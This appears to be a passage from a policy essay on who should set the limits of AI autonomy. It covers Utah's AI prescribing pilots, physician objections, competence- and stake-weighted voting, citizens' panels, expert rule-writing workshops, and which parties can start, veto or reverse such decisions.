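Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memorandum that sets out the timetable and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth.

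Such a command could give practitioners more influence. Its members would learn how autonomous weapons fail in use, and a four-star commander could report those failures to the officials who approve the weapons. But West and Strasiser describe its mission as quickly building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. Officers whose success depends on fielding more of these weapons would have an interest in approving them, much as a developer does. That is a reason to leave certification to testers outside the command, as Kelly's bill would.

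Creating a new command of this kind requires legislation, so Congress has some power to attach conditions. West and Strasiser plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December. If Congress doesn't pass a law, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

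## How can the different judgments be combined?

An official setting a limit on an AI's autonomy may find that doctors and patients disagree and that both have a good claim to be heard. One way to settle the disagreement is to give each group's vote a weight and add up the votes. The weights could depend on how often each group is right or on how much it has to lose, and these two methods can give opposite answers.

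### Weighting by competence

Suppose several judges have to say whether an AI system makes fewer serious errors than the doctors it would replace. The question has a right answer, and each judge gets it right with some probability *p*, whatever the others think. A verdict from such a judge multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 4 for someone who is right 80% of the time and 1.5 for someone who is right 60% of the time. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each judge should get a weight of

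ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and the side with the larger total should win. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no other way of counting the votes is right more often, provided that both answers were equally likely beforehand.

A doctor who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. Three patients who are each right 60% of the time have weights of 0.41 each, or 1.22 together, so the doctor should prevail even if all three disagree. If the doctor were right only 75% of the time, the doctor's weight would fall to 1.10 and the three patients should prevail. The doctor needs to be right more than about 77% of the time to outweigh all three. Giving everyone one vote and tossing a coin to break ties would be right 72% of the time with the 80% doctor, compared with 80% for following the doctor alone.

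The rule also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If approving a dangerous system is five times as bad as rejecting a safe one, an official should approve only when the odds of safety are better than 5 to 1, so the votes in favour must lead by more than ln 5, or 1.61. The 80% doctor's vote alone would then no longer be enough for approval. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and being right about error rates doesn't qualify anyone to choose it.

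Shared errors distort the calculation more. If the three patients all took their opinion from the same news story, they count as one judge with a weight of 0.41, and even the 75% doctor should outvote them. Doctors share sources too. Suppose twenty doctors all rely on one trial by the developer, and such trials mislead one time in five. The twenty will be wrong together one time in five, so their unanimous verdict should count no more than one doctor's. Treating them as independent would put the odds that they are right at about a trillion to one. A software tester who is right 70% of the time, but has run separate tests, would add more than a twenty-first doctor relying on the same trial.

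### Weighting by stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to what they have at stake in it. On this view, one vote each is fair only when the stakes are about equal. If everyone votes for what is best for themselves, and each vote is weighted by how much that person stands to gain or lose, the option with the greater total benefit wins.

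Now suppose that clinicians approve an AI system and patients object. For simplicity, each group counts as a single judge.

| | Clinicians, who approve | Patients, who object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Weight by competence | 1.39 | 0.41 | Approve |
| Weight by stake | 1 | 3 | Reject |

Whether to follow the clinicians' answer or the patients' depends on what they were asked. If they were asked how often the AI makes serious errors, the patients' larger stake is irrelevant, because having more to lose doesn't make anyone better at estimating an error rate. The clinicians' 80% is irrelevant if the question was whether that rate is acceptable in exchange for quicker prescriptions, because that question has no factually correct answer and patients would suffer most of the harm from the errors.

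It is better to use competence to estimate the harm, publish the estimate, and then use stakes to decide whether to accept it. Multiplying the two weights gives a score that neither estimates the harm nor shows whether it is acceptable. The clinicians score 1.39 and the patients 1.22, a narrow approval, but if the patients were right 65% of the time, their score would rise to 1.86 and they would win.

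Neither weight is easy to measure. Telling a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time takes several hundred past verdicts with known answers, and no medical board has judged several hundred AI systems. A doctor's record with patients is a poor substitute because treating patients is a different skill from judging AI. People have a reason to exaggerate their stakes if larger stakes bring more power, and officials tend to fall back on whatever is easy to count, as the Swedish and Finnish councils did with tax. Most patients who use an AI to renew prescriptions risk little and a few risk their lives, but nobody knows beforehand who those few are.

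A financial interest also lowers the weight a person's judgment gets for reliability and raises the weight it gets for their stake in the decision. An anaesthetist whose fees depend on whether hospitals adopt a sedation machine is a less reliable judge of the machine, but has more at stake in the choice.

### How Utah divides the decision

In practice, governments seldom calculate weights. They give different people different powers at different points, as Utah does in its prescribing trials.

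In Utah, a company first proposes what its AI should do and how to measure its safety. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the field, usually the licensing division, also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so each has a veto. Before they sign, outside clinicians review the proposal, a working group of the medical board comments on it, and the company revises it, often several times. New proposals will also go to independent evaluators. Practitioners now have two chances to influence the limits, but officials make the decision. As of July, the Associated Press reported, the five AI specialists overseeing the refill programme included no doctors.

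Patients are not represented in this process. The State of Utah describes its advisory group on healthcare AI as clinicians, researchers and policy experts. A patient can complain to the office or ask for a human doctor, which protects that patient but has little effect on how much autonomy the AI is given.

Nolla Health's acne pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes further than the refill pilots because the AI chooses a treatment. The pilot serves only adults, and the AI can choose only from approved creams and gels. The pilot must turn away anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne. Published accounts of the physician checks differ. The left column follows ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the right column follows the state's description of such pilots.

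| Stage | Medical press | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For up to 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | For 500 patients, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review its decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly |

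On either account, there is no longer a human in the loop after the first stage. To pass that stage, the AI must agree with its reviewers at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. The state says this record must cover hundreds of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless many of them need more than one prescription.

With one prescription for each of 100 patients, an AI whose true agreement rate was 92% would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% by luck. An AI with a true rate of 96%, the figure Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fall short of 95% about one time in five. A few hundred cases would distinguish the two AIs much better.

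The 95% rule also gives practitioners power that the dispute over the medical board has obscured, because their agreement is the standard of correctness even though they don't set the limit. If the doctors and the AI share a mistake, such as prescribing an antibiotic gel too readily, the measure will count it as a success. Who the doctors are also matters, since Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, is Nolla's chief medical adviser.

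### What the doctors object to

The American Medical Association has made two kinds of objection, only one of which depends on evidence. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. That is true, but doctors' small error rate also causes harm at scale, so his objection is a reason to compare the two error rates. The American College of Physicians similarly opposes autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective, although it wants physician oversight even then.

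The association's other objection is about who is in charge. Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates to its 2026 annual meeting voted to seek laws requiring autonomous medical AI to have auditable safety data and to work "at the direction of the treating physician". No trial result could satisfy the second requirement. It would give each doctor a veto over AI for each patient, and a patient without a doctor would have no access to the AI. A physician whose licence covers thousands of prescriptions but who checks only a tenth of them is hardly directing anyone's treatment, though Utah's companies might reply that every prescription already goes out under a physician's licence.

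The weakness of the early evidence gives the doctors a better argument. Doctronic told Fortune that its AI matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal, which is attached to the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, that figure came from its own researchers' comparison of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task from renewing prescriptions. When physicians in Utah checked actual renewals, they agreed with 91% of those the AI recommended. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who is not opposed to AI prescribing, told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

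Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors may well have these fears, but that doesn't affect whether 99.2% was the right figure to quote.

### What the state changed

In April, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot. It complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting, and denied having any financial interest in the outcome. But it invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

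The state has since tightened the terms. Originally, after 250 prescriptions of any kind, Doctronic's AI could have moved to the second phase, in which it sends renewals straight to the pharmacy. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately, and the office must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list, one for irregular heartbeats, and forbids companies to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

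The new counting rule corrects a weakness in the old one, under which the AI could have qualified by renewing mostly blood pressure pills and hardly any blood thinners. Alan Smith, the board's chair, had pointed out that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a true serious-error rate as high as about 1.2%. That might be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner, so it would make sense to require more renewals for more dangerous drugs.

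These changes suggest that a party with no veto can still have some influence, at least when it objects publicly and for good reasons. They don't show how much the board contributed, because consumer groups, academics and journalists were objecting at the same time.

Few results are available so far. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated the cases in which its physicians and the AI disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

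That order is natural for a safety regulator, but it makes acceptable risk hard to judge. The main argument for letting the AI act alone is that some patients would otherwise go without their medicine. If the office approves the next phase before it knows how many such patients there are, it will know how often doctors agree with the AI but not what patients gain in exchange for the risk.

### When should the public decide?

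A citizens' panel can bring in the people who bear the risk. Its members are residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests three tests for when whoever controls a decision about AI should hand it to a democratic process. The case is stronger if the decision harms or benefits other people, if those people can't reasonably opt out, and if the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process.

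Rules for driverless cars and autonomous weapons pass all three tests, while rules for an AI that renews prescriptions do worse on the second, because patients can ask for a doctor. But a panel drawn from the country that owns a weapon would leave out the civilians most at risk, so whoever defines the population the panel is drawn from also decides whose stakes count.

Ovadya and colleagues also grade how much power such a process has, on a scale inspired by the one for self-driving cars.

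| Level | What the democratic process can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Advise, when the company or government asks and on the subject it chooses |
| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the company or government rejects it under a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Make a binding decision |
| 4 | Make binding decisions that start automatically in certain circumstances, such as before each new model |
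| 5 | Also control when and how such processes take place |

AI companies' experiments with public panels have mostly stayed at level 1. For Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI to follow. Anthropic merged and reworded the principles, trained a research model on them, and later used one in a model it released. Meta's Community Forums on AI also only inform the company's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board has more power, since it makes binding rulings on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

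A company can run such a panel, take credit for consulting people and ignore what they said. Ovadya and colleagues, who include designers of these processes and two Meta employees, want companies to move up the scale but warn against moving too fast. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding vote commits the company to a bad decision.

Level 2 looks like a sensible compromise. Anthropic could have reached it by announcing beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject one. The company would have kept a veto, but outsiders could have checked whether it used the veto as promised. The same idea would suit a medical board. Utah could agree that the board's recommendations take effect after thirty days unless the office publishes a reason from an agreed list, such as a conflict with the law or new safety data.

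Some critics would leave all this to elected governments. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies can act faster than legislatures and that AI crosses borders. Both points are fair, but a company can also abandon a panel faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

Choosing people by lot gives everyone the same chance of a seat, however much they have at stake. A fifty-person panel on AI that adjusts insulin doses might include only a handful of people who take insulin. The organisers could reserve seats for them, but deciding how many would again raise the problem of measuring stakes.

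### Practitioners who write the rules

In other experiments, practitioners rather than the public have drafted rules for AI. From January to April 2024, OpenAI and outside researchers held 19 workshops in which nine mental health experts wrote and voted on rules for how a chatbot should answer people in distress. The researchers noticed that the experts wanted to see quickly how a rule would change the chatbot's answers. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built a tool that makes this possible, described in *PolicyPad*. A small group drafts rules in a shared document, and each member can privately try a chatbot that follows the current draft, then bring an interesting answer back to the group.

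In a test of PolicyPad, 22 experts in mental health and law worked in eight groups. Compared with a simpler tool, PolicyPad led to rules that differed more from those OpenAI and Anthropic had already published. Many of the new rules specified when the AI should refer someone to a human expert, or what it should find out early in a conversation before giving advice.

One of practitioners' main weaknesses is that they know the task better than they know the AI. Letting them test rules privately before the group discusses them makes up for this. A therapist who thinks a rule will make the chatbot more cautious can find out in a minute whether it does. Private testing also preserves some independence, so the group is less likely to adopt the first speaker's mistake.

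But a new rule isn't necessarily a good one, and the experiment didn't show that people who followed the chatbot's advice would be better off. A rule about when to refer people to a therapist or a lawyer limits the chatbot's autonomy and also creates work for therapists and lawyers. The rule may still be right, since a chatbot can't visit someone in danger, but people who have tried and failed to find a therapist should have a say in it.

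The selection of experts was narrow too. In the OpenAI workshops, Feng and colleagues counted people as experts only if they had at least two years' experience working with clients and had finished or were pursuing an advanced degree. Those criteria are reasonable for recruiting study participants, but they would exclude people whose expertise comes from practical experience alone, such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers.

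### Who can start, stop and undo a decision

The designs differ most in what happens before and after the experts or the public give their opinion.

| Design | Who sets the agenda? | Who has a veto? | Who can reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilots | The company proposes; the AI office and the licensing division choose what to pursue | Both agencies and the company; at first, also the physician reviewing each prescription | The AI office at any time; the legislature by changing the law |
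| The American Medical Association's condition | The treating physician | The treating physician | The treating physician, for that patient |
| Anthropic's public panel | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's expert workshops | OpenAI and its research partners | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Setting the agenda may matter more than voting at the end. Nobody asked Utah's medical board whether AI should prescribe, only how it could do so safely. Anthropic's panel likewise discussed how an AI should behave, not whether Anthropic should build it. A party that can't choose the questions may win every argument about safeguards and still lose on the decision it cared about. Utah's board could gain some control of the agenda if it had the right to bring one proposal or objection a year to the legislative committee that receives the AI office's annual report.

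Vetoes protect people from bad changes but also keep bad arrangements in place. If every party in Utah had a veto, the AI would never renew a prescription unsupervised, and patients who can't get an appointment would keep running out of pills. The association's condition has this fault, because it protects patients from the AI's mistakes but doesn't help those who can't see a doctor.

The FDA may also have a veto, which it has not used. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's AI might count as a medical device that needs federal approval. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, but it has indicated that it will mostly leave the field alone.

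The power to reverse a decision deserves more attention than it usually gets. When nobody can measure competence accurately, some approvals will be mistakes, so it matters a great deal how soon someone can undo them. Utah handles this fairly well. An AI's permission expires automatically after at most twelve months unless the office extends the pilot, which it may do twice. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe injury within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to approving every prescription.

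That safeguard works only if someone notices the injury and connects it to the AI, which becomes less likely as physicians check fewer cases. A patient whose condition slowly worsens on the wrong drug may never appear in a report. Pharmacists and other doctors in the state would see some of these patients. At present they can complain, and a pharmacist can refer a single prescription to a physician, but neither group can make the company return to full review. The state could let the medical board order such a return for thirty days. The AI office would then make the final decision, and would have to explain publicly if it didn't confirm the order. A mistaken order would slow service for some patients for a few weeks.
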